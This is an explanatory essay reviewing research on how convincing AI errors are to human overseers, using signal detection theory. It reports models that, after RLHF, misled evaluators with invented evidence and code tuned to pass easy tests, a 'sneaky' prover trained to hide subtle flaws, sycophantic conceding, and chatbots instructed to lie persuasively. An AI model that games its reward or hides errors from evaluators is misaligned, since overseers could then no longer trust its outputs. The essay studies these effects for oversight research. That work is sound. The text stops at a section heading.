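A high false positive rate can mean that readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or that they accept almost anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Berger and colleagues used that approach to analyse how people take advice.

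The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of how plausible it is. Correct answers are more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader accepts any answer above a cutoff. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, two numbers describe the reader:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct answers she accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers she accepts, which is the human false positive rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages for correct and wrong answers, and is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of her cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. It measures response bias, and is negative if she tends to accept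 answers and positive if she tends to reject them.

With small samples, H or F may be exactly 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. A reader who accepts all 20 correct answers then has an H of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

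Suppose evaluators test two models and get these results:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 65% |
| d′ | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| c | −0.36 | −0.83 |

Y's false positive rate is 20 points higher than X's, mainly because its readers have a different criterion, c. They are almost as good as X's readers at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they kept their d′ of 0.90 but had the same c as X's readers, they would accept about 46% of wrong answers. Less than 2 of the 20 points therefore come from poorer discrimination, and the rest come from a greater readiness to accept any answer from Y.

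The sycophancy results for GPT-6 Luna Pro show a similar pattern in real data. The model conceded more often to insistent users than to users who appealed to authority, whether the users were wrong or right (82.8% against 55.5% when they were right). *Correction or Manipulation?* reports the same d′, 1.72, for both kinds of pressure, so the model distinguished right users from wrong ones equally well. The criterion c was lower under insistence (−0.07) than under appeals to authority (0.73), which means insistence made the model more willing to concede overall.

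### What each case calls for

If readers are too ready to accept answers, a developer can try to make them more cautious, for instance with a warning, a less confident tone or a reminder of how often the model is wrong. However, more cautious readers also accept fewer correct answers. If Y's readers adopted the criterion of X's readers, they would accept 79% of correct answers instead of 90%.

Caution helps much less when readers discriminate poorly. Suppose readers of a third model, Z, accept 75% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Z has the same false positive rate as Y but a d′ of only 0.29. If Z's readers became cautious enough to lower that rate to 45%, they would accept only about 57% of correct answers, while Y's readers would still accept 78%. Z's readers need a better way to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, such as links to sources, more time or tools for checking.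 Explanations may not be enough. Berger and colleagues expected them to improve discrimination but found no clear pattern across the datasets.

A tendency to accept isn't always a mistake. If most answers are correct, a reader should accept most of them. The criterion that minimises her expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − accuracy)/accuracy × cost of accepting a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a correct one ]

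If Y is 90% accurate, its readers' criterion of −0.83 is best when accepting a wrong answer is about 4.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Y's readers are therefore too trusting on questions where that ratio is higher, such as where the fire exits are, and too suspicious where it is lower, such as when a film was released.

People can also reject advice too often. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the program was 87% accurate and people on their own were 51% accurate, so they would have done better by taking more advice. In another, on the sentiment of book reviews, both were already accurate and the criterion was nearly neutral. Berger and colleagues also tested an alternative in which a person and the program judge each case separately and a second person decides when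 they disagree. For advice to work as well as this method on the book reviews, people would have needed much better discrimination. The method was more accurate than giving people the program's advice in all ten datasets, though it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The criterion c depends on the answers as well as the readers, though it is easy to misread as a trait of the readers alone. If a model writes in a more authoritative style, all its answers may seem more plausible, and c falls even though the readers haven't moved their cutoff. The calculation can't distinguish this from greater trust. Blinding helps because readers who don't know which model they are reading can't bring different expectations to X and Y, so a difference in c must come from the answers.

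More convincing wrong answers also change both d′ and c. If X's readers still accepted 80% of correct answers but 65% of wrong ones, d′ would fall to 0.46 and c to −0.61. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a related effect in a language model that checked answers for errors. The model strongly tended to approve its own answers (c = −1.14) but readily rejected clearly wrong answers from elsewhere. The paper concludes that this tendency reflects the difficulty of the judgement rather than a fixed habit. An evaluator should therefore report H and F along with d′ and c.

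### A study with planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well experts catch errors planted in an AI system's scores. The system, EduPanel, uses three language-model agents to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and the reasons it gave, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned the experts that the system could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been altered.

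Each altered score differed from the system's real one by at least two points. The researchers discarded planted errors that an expert could not verify from the video or on which experts had no clear consensus. This left 26 errors, of which 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. An expert counted as catching an error if she rated her agreement 1 or 2. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the system's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

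The experts accepted 90% of correct scores and 56% of planted errors, which in signal detection terms gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about −0.72. They could tell correct scores from errors to some extent, but were biased toward accepting both. Dong and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.77, which means that an expert's agreement with a planted error was lower than with a correct score about 77% of the time. Unlike the catch rate, the AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff between agreement and disagreement.

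A separate misdirection rate measured how often experts changed their own scores towards the planted score and away from the ground truth. It was 17%, but the denominator is unclear. The experts made 312 ratings on planted errors and revised 21% of them, or about 66. Dong and colleagues describe the misdirection rate as a share of revised ratings, which would be about 11 ratings, but they compare it with a rate of useful revisions calculated from all ratings. If the 17% also referred to all ratings, about 53 of the 66 revisions would have gone in the wrong direction. On either reading, the experts left many more errors unflagged than they adopted, perhaps because they had already committed to a score.

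The ground truth came from one researcher, who had seen the system's comments. With four alternative versions of the ground truth based only on the experts' own first scores, the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 and the misdirection rate stayed between 14% and 17%. The confidence interval for the AUC, 0.74 to 0.80, comes from resampling the videos, so it does not account for the small number of experts. Twelve videos is also a small sample for a bootstrap, but leaving out any one of them barely changed the result.

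Planting gives researchers control over the number, size and direction of the errors. But because the researchers created these errors, the catch rate measures how well the experts check, not how convincing the system's own mistakes are. Planting only errors that could be verified from the video may also have made the task easier. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first watched it. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Errors that require outside knowledge to detect may be among the most persuasive, and this design excludes them.

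## Can training make a model's errors more or less convincing?

Training can make a model's errors more or less convincing. After one form of RLHF, evaluators accepted 65% of a model's wrong answers, up from 41%. Rewarding a model for solutions that a weaker model can check made solutions easier for people to judge. It is much less clear whether the ordinary training of commercial chatbots makes their errors more convincing. The models in the RLHF experiment lacked information they needed, and when other researchers supplied it, the trained model became far more accurate.

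### Two ways to gain approval

RLHF rewards a model for approval, or for a prediction of it. Let a be the model's accuracy, and let H and F again be the shares of correct and wrong answers that people accept:

approval = a × H + (1 − a) × F

A model can gain approval by being right more often or by getting more of its answers accepted, including the wrong ones. Suppose accuracy is 50%, and evaluators accept 70% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. If accuracy rises by ten points, approval rises by only 2.5 points, because evaluators would have accepted many of the newly correct answers even if they had been wrong. If the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept rises by ten points instead, approval rises by 5 points.

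The incentive depends on the evaluators and the model. If evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones, H equals F and extra accuracy doesn't raise approval. If the model is already 95% accurate, raising F by ten points adds only half a point of approval. The formula also leaves out how hard each change is to learn. Writing a confident argument may be easier to learn than solving the problem, or the other way round.

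### An experiment with RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether standard RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing when nobody intends it to, an effect they named "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). Earlier researchers had induced misleading behavior on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive people or by training it to write vulnerable code. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis concerns the gaps between correctness (the "oracle reward"), the verdicts of evaluators with limited time, and the automated imitation of those verdicts that RLHF optimizes (the "training reward").

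A model that learns to exploit its training reward may also mislead evaluators if the reward has the same weaknesses they do. But exploiting a reward doesn't always mislead people. In one earlier case, a model trained on a crude measure of summary quality got high scores for barely readable summaries that people would have rejected.

The reading questions, which were about long passages, came from the QuALITY dataset, and the programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises. The researchers first trained two small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek Coder 7B for programming, to imitate existing answers. They then applied RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a model step by step towards outputs with higher rewards.

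The reading task used two reward models. One was task-specific, trained on human evaluations of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other was a general model trained on 38,716 votes by users of Arena, then called Chatbot Arena.

The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This rule imitates the simple tests that evaluators wrote in the pilot study. Its rewards correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other.

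The 35 evaluators of the reading answers came from the freelancing site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each.

### More approval for wrong answers

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

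| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Human false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin.

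The table also shows that nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approval rises when people accept more answers of any kind, while mistaken verdicts rise when people accept more wrong answers or reject more correct ones. If accuracy stays the same, half the sum of the changes in approval and mistaken verdicts is the number of additional wrong answers accepted per 100 outputs. This is about 11 for the task-specific reward, 8 for the general reward and 14 for programming. By the same reasoning, evaluators accepted about 5 fewer correct answers with the task-specific reward, 1 more with the general reward, and the same number in programming. Evaluators became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones (in signal detection terms, their discriminability fell), so a greater readiness to accept everything can't explain the result.

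The false positive rates come from small samples because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per comparison under the sampling plan. If one person judged each answer, the margin of error on each difference is roughly 13 points either way by the usual formula. All three increases are larger than that, though the programming increase (18.3 points) could be as small as 5 points.

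Wen and colleagues compared each person's mistakes on the two models to check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the increases. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the model trained with RLHF. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Evaluators did not put in less effort on the trained model, and they wrote slightly more tests for its programs.

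Another check replaced the training reward with the oracle reward, which the model earned only for correct outputs. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the reward that imitated human approval. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", as one would expect from a reward that ignores the explanation. In programming, where the output is the program itself, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched correctness better. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward produced a weaker effect, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of it.

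### How the errors got past people

Both the initial model and the trained model invented evidence for their wrong answers in the reading task, but the initial model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model also chose real quotations more skilfully. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. An evaluator noticed that the initial model's quotation did not rule out the Belphins being robots, but found "the evidence needed" for the wrong answer in the trained model's quotations. Checking those quotations against the passage would not have exposed the error, because they were real.

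In programming, the trained model often wrote programs that worked on simple inputs and failed on harder ones. In one case, its program was less wrong than the initial model's but more misleading. It passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was 100% confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The initial model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test and passed none of the full set.

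The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. On another problem, an evaluator found a missing condition in the initial model's program by reading it. The evaluator gave up trying to follow the trained model's program and wrote three tests, all of which the program passed. Evaluators also tended to look for common mistakes, such as a line that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

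Unsurprisingly, a model trained to pass two easy tests produced programs that pass easy tests. But in the human study, this was enough to mislead people who chose their own tests and could run the code for ten minutes.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad outputs without relying on a reader, using a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether it is misbehaving. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a trigger. On the RLHF-trained programming model, the probe did little better than guessing. A method that detects misbehavior that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss errors that arise as a by-product of training.

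### The missing stories

The experiment became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, and at first their rerun of the reading task reproduced its pattern, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The initial model that Wen's team published chose B 88.5% of the time.

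Chandna and colleagues found two likely causes in the code. First, the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Second, the model in training received at most the first 482 tokens of each story, and the full passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o, asked to assess the shortened stories, judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

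These faults removed most of the model's incentive and opportunity to be correct. A reward model without the story can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its H and F in the approval formula are nearly equal, and accuracy earns almost no reward. Even if accuracy had been rewarded, the model being trained could only have guessed at most answers, but it could still improve its arguments, and it did.

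Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, making three main changes. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. (A training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%.) The reward rose along with accuracy, so they no longer saw reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

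They also put the two faults back while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the stories were essential for learning the task, but reward hacking did not return. This contradicts their summary's claim that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking. The choice of base model, the reasoning step or some smaller change must also matter, but they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

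The result also depends on Chandna and colleagues' narrow definition of reward hacking, which counts a run only if the reward goes up while accuracy goes down. If a model's arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, its errors would be more convincing, but the run would not count. Finding out whether this happened would require human readers.

The re-examination also did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are. It did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although that model had the same blind spot. For programming, it inspected the code and data but reports no corrected training run. Around a third of the programming problems exceeded the 384-token limit, so the model received only part of them. The model's programs had the same limit, which may have favored the dense style that evaluators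 found hard to read. But most of the problems were intact, so truncation is a weaker explanation for programming than for the reading task.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the setup as intentional, replying that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. The first author pointed out that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. People with little time can't check every answer against a long document. The original team also argued that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, though they accepted that leading laboratories probably have the resources to use longer ones. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

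The reply is somewhat convincing about the reward model, because many real raters judge answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their ratings would have the same problem. But the judges in that earlier study had other help, such as marks showing which quotations really came from the story. The reply is less convincing about the model in training, because a developer who wants correct answers would not hide the text that contains them. An appendix to the original paper does list the training inputs, which include no passage, but the paper never discusses the omission or the truncation.

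### What remains of the result

The reading experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing. It shows what happened when a small model that could rarely find the answer was trained with a reward that didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Its errors may also be untypical, because a model that nearly always picks the same letter is wrong on about half the questions, easy and hard alike, whereas a capable model is mostly wrong on hard ones.

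The faults in training do not affect the results from human evaluators. The evaluators could read the passage, didn't know which model had written an answer, and judged both models' wrong answers to the same questions. They accepted 46.7% of the first model's wrong answers and 70.2% of the second's. The two models were about equally accurate, so an accuracy benchmark would have rated them almost the same. The missing stories help explain how the second model came to write more convincing arguments, but give no reason to doubt that it did.

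The corrected run also shows how much accuracy can matter. If the original model was wrong half the time and people accepted 70% of its errors, they accepted about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions. This estimate uses the matched rate as a rough substitute for the rate on all errors. The corrected model was wrong on only 28 questions in 100, so its readers would accept fewer than 35 wrong answers even if they believed all of them. If its errors were no more convincing than the original model's were before RLHF, readers would accept about 13.

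Chandna and colleagues consider it clear that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in production systems. Those cases involved feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. But they object that this experiment shows little about how strong the effect is when developers train a model on annotators' ratings in the usual way.

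### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Training can also aim for answers that people can judge more reliably. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

Their method adapts an idea from complexity theory. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. A perfect pair would have two properties:

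- completeness: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them
- soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even if a prover of the same kind is trying to fool it

Soundness means no false positives, even under deliberate attack. Neither people nor language models can achieve this, so the researchers aimed for a verifier that was hard to fool.

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. First, the verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. The prover then receives a problem and one of two roles. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier scores highly, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. In the next round, the new solutions are added to the verifier's training data, so it learns from the wrong solutions that the previous verifier scored highly.

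The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, itself included:

| | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| V′ above 0 | V′ | −V′ |
| V′ of 0 or below | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with V′ values of 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.9, and only the second is wrong. The rewards are 0.8, −0.3, −1 and −1, so the prover is penalised more for each correct but unconvincing solution than for the convincing wrong one. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier then did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different writing styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover by its style without looking for errors.

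To test legibility for people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions. As a baseline, the researchers trained another prover that was rewarded only for correct answers. It solved the most problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even when the answer was right. The contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch errors.

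The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds of training. By the end, contractors judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. According to OpenAI's summary, the method kept about half of the performance gain.

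This is evidence that training can preserve people's ability to judge a model's output, but it isn't a direct measurement of how persuasive the model's errors are. Like total evaluation error, the contractors' accuracy could improve only because they stopped rejecting correct solutions, with no fall in the false positive rate.

Training had the opposite effect on the sneaky prover. Its early solutions contained obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw. One late solution about painting three rooms added the areas correctly but calculated 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the final cost covered four gallons of paint instead of three. Contractors found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. This result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice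 may have affected it.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with no role, whose only reward was the verifier's score. This setup resembles RLHF, with the verifier in place of the reward model. In every round, they trained the prover until it had learned to exploit the verifier and its accuracy had fallen below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting errors generally delayed this drop in accuracy but did not make solutions measurably easier for people to judge. This suggests that a reward model that is harder to fool does not necessarily lead to answers that people can check, though the human data again came from the flawed pilot.

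The verifier's size also matters. The human results came from training with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size. When the verifier was a tenth of that size, the prover produced repetitive nonsense, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The method also requires problems with known answers, and the experiment covered only one fairly easy set of them. It is unknown whether the method would make a legal argument or medical advice easier to judge.

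### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax because their prover had to solve a problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested having one model find the answer by whatever reasoning works best and another turn that reasoning into an explanation for people.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this approach by first training a solver only for correctness, then training a separate "translator" model to rewrite the solver's fixed solution in a form that a weaker model can check. Because the translator is separate, the solver does not have to give up accuracy for clarity.

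If the solver makes a mistake, a faithful translation of its solution should make the mistake easier to see. But the translator could also hide it, for example by inventing a plausible reason for an unjustified step. The errors would then become more convincing even though the solver hadn't changed. Researchers could find out which happens by showing people the same wrong solutions before and after translation.

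### Persuasion and factual accuracy

Developers can also train or instruct a model to persuade, and this may affect how many errors it makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of this question. It was run by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

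Instructing the models to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Another method used a reward model trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models with basic chat training. Adapting the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared would be especially powerful, added less than half a point on average.

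To measure accuracy, the researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of claims as accurate. The share was lower where the models were more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
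| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Imitation of successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

Instructing the most persuasive models to use facts and evidence also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions.

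The two versions of GPT-4o are probably of similar size and differ mainly in the training that followed their initial learning from text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so the comparison can't identify which part of the training was responsible. But it does show that updating a commercial model can make it considerably more persuasive and less accurate.

Persuasion and accuracy can increase together. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But when the researchers changed the instructions or selected replies for their effect on opinion, persuasion rose and accuracy fell.

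The likely reason is the amount of information. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. A model that makes so many claims may run out of accurate ones.

The researchers concluded that inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of persuasion than its cause. When they told the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when they simply told it to use facts. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

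The study cannot show how convincing the false claims were, because participants reported their opinions on the issue, not which claims they believed. Someone might recognise five claims out of 25 as false and still change her mind because of the other 20. Models have become more persuasive since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI changed attitudes more than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. To learn whether such models' errors are also more convincing, researchers would have to ask participants about individual claims, true and false, after the conversation.

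## How often do people accept wrong answers, and do they learn not to?

In recent experiments, people accepted between 21% and 96% of the wrong answers that a chatbot argued for. The share depended on how sure they had been of their own answer and on what they knew about the chatbot's record. When researchers showed them the correct answer after each question, they came to rely less on a chatbot that was always wrong. Without this feedback, they trusted it about as much as one that was always right.

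### An adviser with a track record

The evidence on feedback comes mainly from four preregistered experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 30 two-option reasoning questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. One asks whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. In a trial run, 90 students answered only 47% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

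Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to make false statements. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

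The first four conversations established the assistant's track record, with the assistant arguing for the correct answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. Like Berger and colleagues' measure, this count leaves out people who already agreed with the assistant, so the results are not directly comparable with human false positive rates.

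In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. These are the shares who switched in the fifth conversation:

| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 95% | 90% |
| Right twice | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong four times | 61% | 89% |

The assistant argued for the wrong answer in about half of these conversations, and students switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When students received feedback and the assistant had a perfect record, it persuaded 96% of them of a wrong answer.

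The rates are so high partly because the researchers chose a fifth question on which the student had been very unsure, with an average confidence of just over 20%. They estimated that about 40% of such students would switch by chance. But among students who had just seen the assistant fail four times, 61% switched to its answer, even though the group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

### Talking people out of correct answers

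The third experiment was a harder test of the assistant. The fifth question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, which the first two experiments had not done. Some students also got a bare hint instead of a conversation, a single line stating which answer was correct, without reasons. The shares who gave up their correct answer were:

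| | Conversation | Bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, right four times | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, wrong four times | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, right four times | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, wrong four times | 48% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied far more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, they relied slightly more on the one that had always been wrong, but the gap (48% versus 38%) could easily be due to chance. The two groups totalled 97 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points either way by the usual formula. The experiment could therefore also have missed a modest advantage for the helpful assistant, although the second experiment found almost none.

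Feedback seems to have made the assistant that was always wrong less successful here (21% instead of 48%) and the one that was always right more successful (67% instead of 38%). Jones and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and mostly lose it rather than gain more. They rely on their fourth experiment, in which 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot switched in the first conversation. That left little room for an increase, and the share after four correct answers, 90%, was not significantly higher. An unplanned comparison that better balanced right and wrong advice did show a rise, from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore add some trust, particularly when people are sure of their own answer.

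Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but a good record helped both. The record's effect on the share of people who switched did not differ significantly between the two. This fits a simple explanation in which people learn whether a source is usually right or usually wrong, without needing to develop a rapport with the chatbot.

Students who got no feedback could partly tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. During the first four conversations, those who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet after rejecting about half of its wrong answers, they trusted it no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

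### Human advisers and the advantage of being right

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers recruited adults online in the United States, with an average age of 37. Of these, 263 received advice, and all 263 got feedback. Their adviser was right either every time or half the time. Human advisers had to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not they believed it.

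Over all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference too small to show any effect of the record.

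One possible reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain why their answer was right. Even when they argued for the correct answer, 35% of their conversations included a false statement, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback would have confirmed the adviser's answer, but a false explanation may have undone some of the benefit.

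People were somewhat better at resisting wrong answers than right ones:

| Fifth question | GPT-5 | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a correct answer | 78% | 65% |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 63% | 33% |
| d′ | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| c | −0.55 | 0.03 |

The last two rows apply the signal detection formulas to these shares. People were much readier to accept GPT-5's answers than human advisers' answers, and they seem to have been worse at telling GPT-5's right answers from its wrong ones. This second difference is uncertain because, although the tendency to accept right answers more often than wrong ones was statistically clear for human advisers and borderline for GPT-5, the difference between the two was not significant.

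The researchers pooled the four experiments and found that how much being right helped a chatbot persuade people depended on how confident they were in their first answer. At 50% confidence, the chatbot was about as likely to talk someone into a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% confidence, its success rate was about 17 points higher when it was right. Bare hints showed no such advantage, so the difference probably comes from hearing the arguments rather than from the right answer looking more plausible.

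### Errors made on instruction

These chatbots gave wrong answers because the researchers instructed them to. Their errors may be more convincing than spontaneous ones, because the researchers also told them to persuade as effectively as possible and allowed them to lie. When a chatbot had to defend a wrong answer, 94% of the conversations contained false statements.

Wrong answers assigned to a chatbot could be less convincing than its own mistakes, because a model that makes a mistake on its own presumably picks an answer it can argue for. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The chatbot sometimes had to argue that the starter would reach half its ten-day size on day 5 instead of day 9, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations. Conceding was rare overall (4% of chatbot conversations), but chatbots rarely persuaded people after conceding. When people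 had disagreed with the chatbot at first, they adopted its assigned answer 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% of the time if it conceded.

An assistant that is always wrong is also much easier to learn about than a real one. Someone who uses a chatbot with 95% accuracy gets one wrong answer in 20 on average, so even perfect feedback would take a long time to reveal where it fails. People seldom get perfect feedback, because the result of a diet or a job application, for example, arrives late and has many causes.

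### When people choose whether to ask

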